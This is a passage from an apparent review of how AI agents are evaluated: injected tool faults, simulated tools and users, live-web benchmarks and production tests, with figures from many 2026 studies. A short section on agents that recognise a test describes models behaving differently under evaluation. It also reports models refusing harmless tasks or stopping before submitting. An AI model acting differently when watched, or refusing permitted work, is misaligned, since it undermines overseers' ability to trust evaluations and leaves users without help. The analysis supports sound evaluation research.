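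The weights are also shares of reports, so they don't show how often failures occur. The 42,411 threads without a failure can't show this either, because they are discussions, not successful calls. In the experiment, the injector drew a fault in every run that called a tool, so the score of 3.23 roughly describes what happens after a fault. As with AgentNoiseBench, a company would also need to know what share of its own tasks meet such faults, which the profile does not include.

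#### Faults that almost never fired

The experiment provides almost no evidence about short faults, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults the injector fired across all the runs were transient or intermittent. There were so few partly because of their small weights and partly because of how the injector handles intermittent faults.

Iannillo and colleagues set the chance that an intermittent fault occurs on a given call to 0.3 times the ratio of intermittent to permanent reports. For explicit errors, this is 0.3 × 669 / 9,075, or 2.2 percent. The injector can trigger the fault on 4.3 calls on average, so a run assigned an intermittent error averages about 0.1 faults, and most such runs have none. Intermittent faults had 8 percent of the weight but produced 6 events, or 0.3 percent.

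Iannillo and colleagues explain that they designed the formula for a different schedule from the one in the released software. A more serious problem is that the ratio of 669 to 9,075 compares how many reports describe each kind of fault. It doesn't measure how often an intermittent fault takes effect while it is present, which is what the injector needs.

The agents' behaviour changes the mix of faults further. Permanent incorrect outputs had 12.5 percent of the weight but made up 28.9 percent of the faults that fired. Agents kept calling a tool that returned wrong results because those results looked like successes, but they stopped sooner when they received error messages. Even a perfectly calibrated profile controls only what the injector draws, and the agent partly determines how many faults it receives.

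Short faults deserve better coverage, because how long a fault lasts seems to matter a great deal. In the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, most faults vanished when the software retried the call, and agents lost about 3 percent of their clean score. Here most faults never went away, and agents lost 60 percent. The tasks, models and scoring also differ, but duration probably explains some of a gap this large. These data don't show how agents cope when faults come in bursts.

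#### Better records

Logs of individual tool calls would fill several of the gaps. A company that stores the time, tool and outcome of every call can compute how often each tool fails, how long the failures last, and whether other tools fail at the same time. Its logs also include the transient errors that nobody reports.

Logs also miss some faults. When a tool returns the wrong price without raising an error, the log entry looks like a success, and the fault comes to light only when somebody notices and complains. Such content errors make up 19.1 percent of the mined profile. A good profile would probably take rates and durations from logs and silent errors from bug reports.

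It would also need more kinds of faults. MCP-Injector cannot produce truncated responses, results with missing parts, or changes in a tool's data format, which are all on Gupta's hand-made list.

### Whether simulated tools behave like real ones

Iannillo and colleagues added synthetic faults to real tools. Most synthetic environments have no real service underneath and imitate the tools too. A poor imitation introduces faults that nobody chose and leaves out others that the real service has.

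#### Programs written from real responses

Tools tied to personal accounts, such as chat and calendar apps, are hard to use in a public benchmark. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built copies of them. Using test accounts, they sent valid requests to the real servers and recorded the responses. They then had a language model produce invalid variants, with missing fields, wrong data types or contradictory values, and recorded those responses too. Finally, a language model wrote a program for each tool to reproduce the recorded behaviour.

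To check the result, they replayed 25 successful and 25 failed calls, recorded from the 14 tools of the workplace app Lark, on the copies. The copies matched the real tools on success or failure in 47 of the 50 cases (94 percent). Copies written from the documentation alone matched in 29 cases (58 percent), wrongly rejecting 13 valid requests and accepting 8 invalid ones. This shows that a tool's documentation may leave out much of its behaviour.

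This is direct evidence, since the reference is a real service, but it is limited. It includes only 50 calls, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 84 to 98 percent, and it covers only Lark, one of the benchmark's 12 personal apps. If the calls came from the same pool that the language model used to write the programs, the figure is also somewhat inflated.

Before each replay, Wang, Niu and colleagues rebuilt the account's exact state at the time of the original call. This is a fair way to isolate the logic of a tool, but it means that an error in one call could not affect the next, whereas in a task of 20 calls it would.

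The check also leaves out unprompted failures. During response collection, a second language model separated proper error messages from calls that failed unexpectedly, and only the verified calls went into the pool. The copies therefore learn to reject a bad request as the real tool would, but not to time out on a good one. A simulator can score 94 percent on this test without producing any of the unprompted failures that matter for robustness.

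#### Language models in the role of tools

Some developers don't write a program to simulate each tool and instead have a language model make up the tool's response. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 400 single tool calls from 167 synthetic environments. The model received the stored data before the call, the call itself and the tool's source code, and had to give the tool's response and every change to the data. The correct answer came from running the code.

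Seven leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted the stored data correctly 99 to 100 percent of the time when a call should change nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it should change something. Accuracy was 36 to 72 percent for a single change and at most 4 percent for five. Turning on the models' reasoning mode barely helped: they were correct on 19 to 25 percent of calls that change data. A larger sample of 1,300 calls showed a similar decline.

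One of the calls checks a one-time passcode and has to update five stored values. Six of the seven models returned the right message, but none of the seven got all five values right. An agent could therefore read that the code was accepted and then find that the session was still locked. In another case, four models rejected three valid wildlife observations, and three of those models reported valid latitudes, such as 38.75, as invalid. An evaluator might wrongly blame the agent for failing there.

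The scoring marks a whole prediction wrong if any value is wrong, and some values are impossible to predict. For example, one of the five passcode values is the time of the check. Clock times and similar values appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they can't explain about three quarters of those failures. In the passcode case, only one model got the other four values right.

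The test is easier than simulating a tool in practice, where a language model usually has to track the state of the data from the conversation and often has no source code to follow. Its mistakes also carry over into later calls, whereas Liu and colleagues scored each call separately.

The figures are not comparable with MCP-Persona's 94 percent because Wang, Niu and colleagues asked whether a call succeeded or failed, while Liu and colleagues asked for an exact copy of the data after the call. The references used to judge the simulations also differ. The environments in *EnvSimBench* come from the pipeline of Song and colleagues, so its tests measure whether a model can follow a made-up program, not whether that program resembles any real service.

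Specialised training helps a little. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples of this task, and it predicted the stored data correctly in 45.3 percent of all cases, compared with 42.3 percent for the best large model. It did almost as badly as the others on calls with five or six changes.

#### A simulator trained on recorded traffic

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on a much larger set of tool-use records, with 241,949 pairs of requests and responses left after cleaning an initial 747,226. The simulator first applies rules that check whether a request is valid and sometimes inject a rate limit or network failure. It then returns a stored response if one fits the request. Otherwise, a language model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the pairs, writes a new one.

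The simulator's normal responses are fitted to real records, but its faults still come from a setting chosen by hand. Yue and colleagues used an error rate of 5 percent when they generated example runs for training, and they cite no records as the source of that figure.

They describe the pairs as real-world data, which is mostly fair, but about 10,000 come from Simia, a project in which, according to Liu and colleagues, language models generate the tool responses. Yue and colleagues also used rules and language models to correct and standardise the pairs, and discarded about two thirds of them. If the discarded pairs included broken or half-finished responses, the simulator learned from cleaner data than the original records.

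The simulator's prompt contains the tool's documentation and the current request, but no record of earlier calls. This is fine for a weather service but could be a serious flaw for a shop, where an agent that looks up an order, cancels it and looks it up again may receive the stored response from before the cancellation.

Yue and colleagues report no comparison between the simulator and live tools, so their evidence for its fidelity is indirect. Their small agent's success rate on ToolBench, a set of tasks built on public web services, rose from 32 to 50 percent after practice in the simulator. This shows that the simulator is useful for training, but an inaccurate simulator can be useful too. The result is even weaker evidence of fidelity because ToolBench's training data supplied 44 percent of the cleaned pairs, so the simulator and the test share much of their material.

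A fuller check would replay whole recorded tasks, including their outages, on a simulator without resetting the data between calls. It would then compare the simulator's final state with the real one, and the frequency and length of the simulator's failures with those in the logs.

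## The case for testing on live systems and with real people

Recorded calls show how a service responded to past agents. A new agent may send requests that nobody recorded, the service may have changed since, and customers will react to what the agent writes. In the strictest version of the case for live testing, a high score in a simulation therefore shows only that the agent can handle that simulation. The score applies to real use only as far as the simulation resembles the real service, and developers seldom measure how closely it does.

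Li and colleagues describe several ways synthetic environments fall short even when they contain no errors. Developers simplify the tasks and the available actions to save money, which removes long chains of steps that depend on one another. They generate scenarios from templates, so agents can overfit to a few patterns. They also do little to model user behavior, response delays and interface changes. Fidelity checks on environments written as programs mostly test whether the rules match the intended task, or whether experts find the tools useful. Neither check measures whether agents do as well on the real service as they do in the simulation.

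Adding noise fills only some of these gaps. For *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated websites for 934 tasks and added pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. They acknowledge that their shops have tens to hundreds of products, while real ones have millions. An agent might complete a task in the small shop by reading the whole catalogue, which wouldn't be feasible in a real one. Their sites also can't reproduce prices that change by the second, several people editing the same document, or data that persists on a server.

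### How small differences add up

A simulation can be nearly right at every step and still give a misleading score. Nearly right here means that, after any history, the distribution of the agent's next observation in the simulation is within a small ε of the real one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

1. Two distributions within ε of each other overlap by at least 1 − ε. We can therefore pair a simulated run with a real one so that both produce the same next observation with probability at least 1 − ε.
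2. The agent sees only its history. While the two histories match, it chooses actions with the same probabilities, so the paired runs can also share their actions.
3. The runs therefore stay identical for *H* observations with probability at least (1 − ε)^*H*.
4. Identical runs get the same score, so only runs that split can make the success rates differ. (If the score also depends on the final database, we count its contents as one more observation.)

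This gives

|real success rate − simulated success rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^*H* ≤ *H*ε

With ε = 0.02 and *H* = 30, the simpler bound *H*ε allows a gap of 60 percentage points, while the tighter bound allows about 45. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same overlap argument to improve a standard result on imperfect models in reinforcement learning. They point out that the older linear bound keeps adding errors after all the probability has already been misplaced.

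An agent can succeed much less often on a live system than in a simulation. For example, suppose login sessions never expire on a simulated website but expire at 2 percent of steps on the real one. An agent that never recovers from an expired session, but otherwise makes no mistakes, succeeds on 100 percent of 30-step tasks in the simulation and 55 percent on the real site. A second agent that differs only in recovering nine times out of ten gets the same 100 percent in the simulation but 94 percent on the real site.

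This bound describes a worst case, because total variation counts every difference in the text, including harmless ones. If a simulated tool writes its timestamps in a different format from the real one, ε is 1 and the bound allows any gap, even though the change wouldn't affect most agents. Other differences matter much more. Wang, Niu and colleagues found that tool copies written from documentation tended to return generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes. An agent can't tell from "request failed" what to fix, as it could from "token expired". The bound treats both kinds of difference alike, so it shows that a large gap is possible but doesn't show how likely one is.

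Short tasks also limit how large the gap can get. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a study in which 68 percent of agents in production ran for at most 10 steps before a person had to step in. Over 10 steps, an ε of 0.02 allows a gap of about 18 points.

A simulation may rank agents correctly even when its success rates are wrong. If real faults lower every agent's success rate by about the same proportion, the best agent in the simulation is also the best in use. The two agents in the login example show that the ranking can change, so checking it requires comparing simulated and real results.

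### What agents score on live websites

In early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of nearly 90 percent on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 websites. In the best-known comparison, *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) ran six agents on 300 tasks they had written or collected for 136 live websites, and had people grade every run. OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61 percent and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56 percent. The other four agents scored between 28 and 31 percent. They included Browser Use, which had a reported score of about 90 percent on WebVoyager.

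WebVoyager and the benchmark by Xue and colleagues both run on live websites, so their results differ because of the tasks and the grading, not because one is simulated. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that types a query into Google and opens one of the results. It solved 51 percent of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22 percent of a sample of their own tasks. WebVoyager's automatic grader agreed with human graders only about three quarters of the time, and it often passed runs in which the agent's closing message contained made-up claims.

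In *Back to Basics* (2026), one agent scored 60.3 percent on the full WebVoyager set and 25.7 percent on the full set from Xue and colleagues. Both sets used live websites, so the choice of tasks and graders can change a score by more than 30 points even when the setting stays the same.

Later live tests have also produced modest scores:

- *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 12 language models in two agent frameworks on the tasks from Xue and colleagues. The best combination, GPT-5 in a framework called SeeAct, reached 42.3 percent.
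- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, tested eight models on 153 tasks across 144 live websites, such as placing orders, booking appointments and applying for jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 33.3 percent, and GPT-5.4 managed 6.5 percent.
- *EverydayBench* (2026), published in November, has 77 tasks on the live web. The best of 23 agent configurations passed 54.55 percent.

Zhang and colleagues stress that the same models score far higher on established benchmarks in closed environments. But their own tasks differ from those benchmarks because they require models to fill in long forms correctly and submit them. They also ran every model in the same browser framework, which may suit some models better than others. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 tool calls per task and quit 85 of its 153 runs, so it might do badly on a copy of the website too.

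Some of the failures come from the live setting. Agents ran into systems that block automated visitors, and some kept retrying. Few closed environments contain such defences, so only a live test would have found the problem. But the stronger agents in *EverydayBench* most often lost points for claiming more than their cited page supported, and a test on saved pages could expose that just as well.

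### Whether rankings carry over

To isolate the effect of the setting, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks in both simulated and real conditions. Robotics has come closest, and its results show that simulated rankings can be excellent for some kinds of task and poor for others. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated results with 752 real attempts at picking up objects and found a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical ranking. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compared nine models on six shared tasks and found rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure. Performance was generally lower on the real robots, especially for tasks that need precise alignment, such as inserting tubes.

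The evidence is thinner for web agents. Yuan and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro ranks first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet second on both their generated websites and an independent benchmark of 100 hard tasks. They also count third place as a match, although it went to GPT-5.2 on their websites and GPT-5 on the other benchmark. They did no formal correlation study, and agreement among three models could easily be luck.

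ClawBench gives some reason to doubt that model rankings on generated websites hold on live ones. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 76 to 67 percent on the generated websites, but Gemini 3 Flash beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro by 19 to 10 percent on the live ones. The tasks and frameworks also differ, so these results do not refute it.

### Agents in production

Companies that run agents can compare an offline score with what happens to customers. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe a customer service agent for Meituan's food delivery business in seven regions. They wanted to replace GPT-5.4, the model then in use, with a smaller model of their own. They trained it on past conversations, then improved it in five rounds using its own mistakes. They tested each version in simulation, and a review process checked the simulated conversations for errors. They also ran the smaller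 model and GPT-5.4 side by side with real customers.

| Measure | First version | Latest version | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases completed correctly | 93.0% | 94.1% | higher than both |
| Conversations with a confirmed error | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | 0 |

The completion rate would have been a poor guide to satisfaction. It rose by only 1.1 points while satisfaction rose by 6.3, and GPT-5.4 still had a higher completion rate than the new model even though customers were about equally happy with both. The new model's median delay is also 27.7 percent shorter, which customers may like but a test of correct outcomes doesn't measure.

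However, the simulation provided more information than its completion rate alone. Its error rate fell by more than two thirds as satisfaction rose. Jiang and colleagues combine the completion and error rates into one score, on which the latest version (96.07) and GPT-5.4 (96.10) are nearly equal, much like their satisfaction ratings. Part of the apparent gap between simulation and reality therefore came from what the evaluators counted.

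*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer match at the Brazilian bank Nubank, where offline scores correlated strongly with business results. The bank tested five agents on real customers, assigning some to the new agent and others to an older version. The agent for card deliveries raised the net promoter score, a survey measure of whether customers would recommend the service, by 37 points and the share of cases solved without human staff by 29 points.

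This is good evidence that offline tests can guide development, but it concerns versions of one company's agent. If a team improves an agent steadily, nearly any sensible offline score will rise along with customer satisfaction. A harder test would be predicting which of two similar versions customers will prefer. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) proposes roughly this, with the offline prediction fixed before the live experiment starts and both results recorded with their margins of error. Over many experiments, a company would learn how far to trust its offline test.

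Nubank's live tests also revealed a naturally occurring fault. The agent that explains products resolved slightly fewer cases without help from staff than its predecessor did. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues attribute this to brief failures in requests to the language model. An offline test with a stable connection would have missed the drop.

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75 percent of the teams in the case studies had no benchmark set and relied on live experiments, user feedback and monitoring instead. This is better evidence of what is practical for them than of which method is more accurate. Benchmarks rarely fit a company's own work, although *AlphaEval* (2026) has turned companies' requirements into 94 automated tasks.

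### Agents that recognise a test

Simulated scores could also mislead if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently. The bound above covers this case, since an agent can only tell two settings apart if its observations differ. Added noise might make recognition easier, because a customer who asks the same question three times in one message looks staged. The evidence from live websites in 2026 is indirect. Six of the eight models in ClawBench often reached the final confirmation step and then did not submit, and some models refused harmless tasks that had real consequences. If the same models would submit in an obvious sandbox, sandbox scores are too high. But Zhang and colleagues have no sandbox version of their tasks for comparison, so the hesitation may be unrelated to recognising a test. They also added no noise, so this evidence does not concern robustness scores.

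### The weaknesses of live tests

A live test can't be repeated exactly. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from an older benchmark and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *RMSWeb* (2026) runs all its models within the same period because scores drift as websites change. This makes the comparison between those models fair, but an agent tested next year will face different websites. *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that important changes to websites take so long that it is impractical to measure robustness to them on the live web, and that defences against automated visitors will probably get stricter.

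Maintaining the task list also affects the score. *Back to Basics* removed 107 WebVoyager tasks that were outdated or that no agent could complete from its network, and the same agent's score rose from 60.3 to 69.2 percent. The automatic grader had marked 17 of the removed tasks as completed, so either some of them were still possible or the grader was too lenient. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that the benchmark's success criteria are ambiguous and that the variation in its scores between runs is unknown. Such variation could hide a robustness gap of five or ten points.

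Live tests can miss rare faults. If a fault never appears in a live test of 300 tasks, evaluators can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it affects at most about 1 percent of tasks. They learn nothing about how the agent would respond to the fault, so they still need fault injection to test that.

When an agent fails on a live website, the cause is often unclear. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that such failures mix the agent's own limitations with actions the website did not allow and information it did not provide. ClawBench generally counts a run as failed if the website blocks the agent. This is reasonable for measuring whether a user gets an appointment, for example, but less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the agent recovers from errors. Randomly assigning customers to two versions of an agent shows which one does better, but not why. Business measures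 can also be misleading. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues warn that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing difficult customers to human staff.

Live tests can also hurt people. A bank's agent can lose a customer's money in a single conversation, and a test that manipulates search results could mislead the search engine's users. *SafeSearch* (2025) rejects live tests of that kind and simulates unreliable search results instead.

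Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the harm by blocking the final request that would place the order or send the application. In a check with human users, the block worked on all 153 tasks. But it also prevents the website from responding to that request, so this live test can't include some of the most important faults, such as a declined payment or a booking that times out and may or may not have gone through.

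Meituan and Nubank protect customers by requiring each new version to pass an offline test before it goes live. Their live results therefore cover only the versions that passed, and the companies don't learn how customers would have rated the rest.

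## Whether simulated users behave like people

The simulated customer is the part of a synthetic environment that researchers have compared most directly with its real counterpart. Two groups kept the agent, tools and tasks of τ-bench but had people type the customer's messages. In both studies, the agent's success rate with people differed from its rate with simulators, though not always in the same direction.

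### 451 people in the simulator's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Three people played the customer in each of the 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

They describe behaviour along four dimensions (communication style, information pattern, clarification and error reaction), each made up of simple counts of words and phrases. For a count with value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the similarity is

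100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 29.0 percent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's, a similarity of about 7. People were polite in 15.3 percent of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0 percent, a similarity of about 48.

The User-Sim Index averages the four dimensions and two further scores. One measures how closely the agent's success rates with the simulator match its rates with people. The other measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers.

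| Component | Examples of what it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness, dashes | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information pattern | Names and order numbers per message | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | Hedging, questions, pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
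| Task outcomes | Agent's success by task difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** |

The scores for people come from comparing groups of participants with each other, so a perfect simulator would score about the same. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. About two fifths of its shortfall comes from communication style, and only about 4 percent from task outcomes. A simulator loses points for using too many dashes even if they don't affect the agent, so a low index alone is not evidence of misleading success rates.

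Conversely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's task outcomes as closely as the groups of people matched each other, but its index was only 60.3. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1.

The transcripts show how such differences might help an agent. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, then confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

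The agent succeeded on 63.6 percent of tasks with people and on up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. Most of the general-purpose models raised the success rate, but by different amounts. Judging by its outcome score, GPT-4o changed the overall rate by less than 10 points. With four small models trained to imitate users or characters, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the script, not to realism. One of the four sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

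### Errors in both directions

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether the error depends on the task. They ran τ-bench's retail tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose 18 tasks, three at each simulated success rate (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent). Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of the tasks with the same agent. The instructions left out the customers' names and personalities so that people would write as they normally do.

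Their main measure is the calibration error, the average distance between the two success rates across levels of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the agent's success rates with people and with simulators at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. Suppose half the conversations concern hard tasks and half concern easy ones. The agent succeeds on 20 percent of the hard tasks and 80 percent of the easy ones with simulators, and on 40 percent and 60 percent with people. The overall success rate is 50 percent in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points.

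The actual results had a similar pattern. Agents succeeded in 45.2 percent of conversations with US participants and 50 percent of those with the simulator, a difference of only about 5 points, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60 percent of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people.

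The result for the hardest tasks is partly an effect of how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. An agent with a one in five chance of completing a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks in the 0 percent group were probably possible with the simulator, and new simulated runs would have scored above zero. Chance doesn't explain the result for the moderate tasks in the same way, because new simulated runs of those would tend to move towards the agent's average for all retail tasks, about 68 percent, and the human result was much lower. With three tasks at each level, though, one odd task could account for much of the difference.

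The choice of simulator also affected scores. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same GPT-4o agent scored 67.0 percent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9 percent when Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference of nearly 9 points is large enough to reverse the ranking of two similar agents if their developers used different simulators.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. Its calibration error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Agents succeeded in 50.6 percent of conversations with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second. This difference in success remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, where the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent,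 though the second figure comes from only 22 participants.

The study can't isolate dialect as the cause because the groups also differed in race. One clue to the cause is that agents more often took the right action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item, for the second group (39.0 versus 25.2 percent of conversations). Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5 to 46.2 percent, with no significant differences between countries.

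#### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that most simulators raise the overall success rate, and Seshadri and colleagues found that a modest overall difference can hide larger errors in both directions. Zhou and colleagues also calculated a calibration error, but it uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a simulator made a given kind of task too easy or too hard. The studies also used different agents, and only one included airline tasks. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score therefore wouldn't correct the errors.

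#### Customers with nothing at stake

Both studies paid people to play customers from written instructions, and neither observed real customers. This could bias the results either way. Participants have to keep track of somebody else's order and can make mistakes that a real buyer would not. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the user alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulators. Some of the human errors may come from misreading the instructions.

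But participants lose no money when a refund fails, and they are paid to finish the conversation. Customers with a real stake might argue longer or give up. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out conversations in which people had played their roles badly. The screening makes the comparison between people and simulators fairer, but it could remove some of the careless behaviour that agents encounter in real use.

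#### What this means for added user noise

Developers who add user noise usually start from a simulated customer that already behaves unlike a person. The difference between 63.6 and 77.8 percent is larger than the average 8-point drop that AgentNoiseBench's five types of user noise caused on τ²-Bench. The agents and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the choice of simulator can matter as much as the noise. If the simulator is too easy, adding noise could bring an agent's score close to its success rate with human users by accident, even though its failures are quite different.

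Adding vague requests probably makes the simulator more like people, since people disclosed less at a time. Long-winded or repetitive messages seem to make it less realistic, because people's messages were often only a few words long.

### Prompting simulators to act like people

One remedy is to tell the simulator how people behave. Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt for GPT-5-mini, instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks.

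| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing frustration or other emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing the approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Calibration error | | 0.18 | 0.29 |
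| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the early release of information moved closer to human levels, but uncertainty overshot them and emotion fell by half. The index dropped 6.3 points, and the calibration error reported by Zhou and colleagues rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

This was a small test of one prompt and one model, and Zhou and colleagues do not conclude that prompting can never work. The score for error reactions fell from 73.6 to 50.1, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the index. That score is unstable because it depends on rare events. If people make accusations in 0.1 percent of messages and a simulator never does, their similarity on that measure is 0, although the two would be hard to tell apart in practice. The score also counts frustrated words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The higher calibration error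 is more worrying because it concerns what the agent achieved.

Seshadri and colleagues got similarly mixed results from smaller changes. When they told the simulator to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a name and city from a particular country lowered the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. With only 18 tasks and five simulated runs of each, some of this variation is likely due to chance.

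#### More human, less accurate

A larger comparison supports the concern that human-like behaviour and accurate outcomes do not always go together. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) creates detailed profiles of difficult customers for existing tasks. In one, a shopper who wants to exchange a jacket is socially anxious and typing one-handed on a cracked phone in a crowded subway train. The simulator is supposed to write in short bursts full of typos and hold back information.

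In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) tested this method against 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues. They also tested their own method, CUE, which turns the style of a recorded conversation into instructions for the simulator. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its rate with people.

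| Model playing the customer | No persona | Difficult personas | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 35 |

The difficult personas increased the error with all three models, even though they were much harder for a language model judge to tell from people than simulators without personas. With Gemini, the share of failures blamed on the user was 67 percentage points away from the human share, compared with 12 points without a persona. CUE helped with Gemini, made no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini and made things worse with Llama. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend checking task outcomes directly instead of inferring them from how human a simulator seems.

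Difficult personas, like unusually severe tool faults, can expose an agent's weaknesses, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it will succeed with ordinary customers.

### Simulators trained on human conversations

Language models sold as assistants learn to be clear and helpful, so they are poorly prepared to play an impatient customer. Several groups have therefore trained models on the human side of real conversations. The models of this kind in Zhou and colleagues' study gave poor early results, but they were small and struggled with complicated scripts.

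*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer simulator with 9 billion parameters, trained in three stages. The model first learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. It then trained on 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, it trained on 13 difficult behaviours in customer service scenarios, with rewards for producing them naturally and at a plausible moment.

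The list of behaviours is useful on its own because it comes from what people did and thought. The most common behaviour, at 40.7 percent of the instances found, was judging an answer by a standard the person had never stated. The next most common were adding requirements after the assistant had made progress (13.4 percent) and not fully answering a clarifying question (11.1 percent). A language model labelled the instances, and the counts describe this sample, not users in general. Unlike a vague customer, one with an unstated standard may sound clear, so the agent may have no sign that it should ask.

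MIMESIS had a calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 as the simulator and 0.081 between groups of people. On a version of the User-Sim Index without the survey ratings, MIMESIS scored 80.2 and Osim-8B, another trained simulator, scored 80.4. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7 and people scored 91.8. MIMESIS still did not write like people, and scored only 51.8 for communication style.

The calibration result may mix data from two agents. Phan and colleagues describe the agent as GPT-5.5, but their human success rate of 63.6 percent and their other human reference values match those Zhou and colleagues collected with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused the older data, GPT-5.5's success rate with people is unknown and might be higher. In that case, a simulator that reproduces the 63.6 percent figure is too hard, and the comparison exaggerates how easy the other simulators are.

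Another way to judge a simulator is by the assistant it helps to train. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained against an ordinary role-playing model to the untrained one only 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained against a simulator built from human messages to the untrained one 58 percent of the time.

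In a separate automated test on tasks from real users, adding personas to the role-playing simulator improved the resulting assistant, but that assistant still did worse than the one trained with the human-based simulator. Using a larger role-playing model did not clearly help. These were chat assistants without tools, so the results may not extend to agents that take actions such as issuing refunds. However, having people judge the final assistants avoided the need to define human-likeness.

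#### Testing the tests

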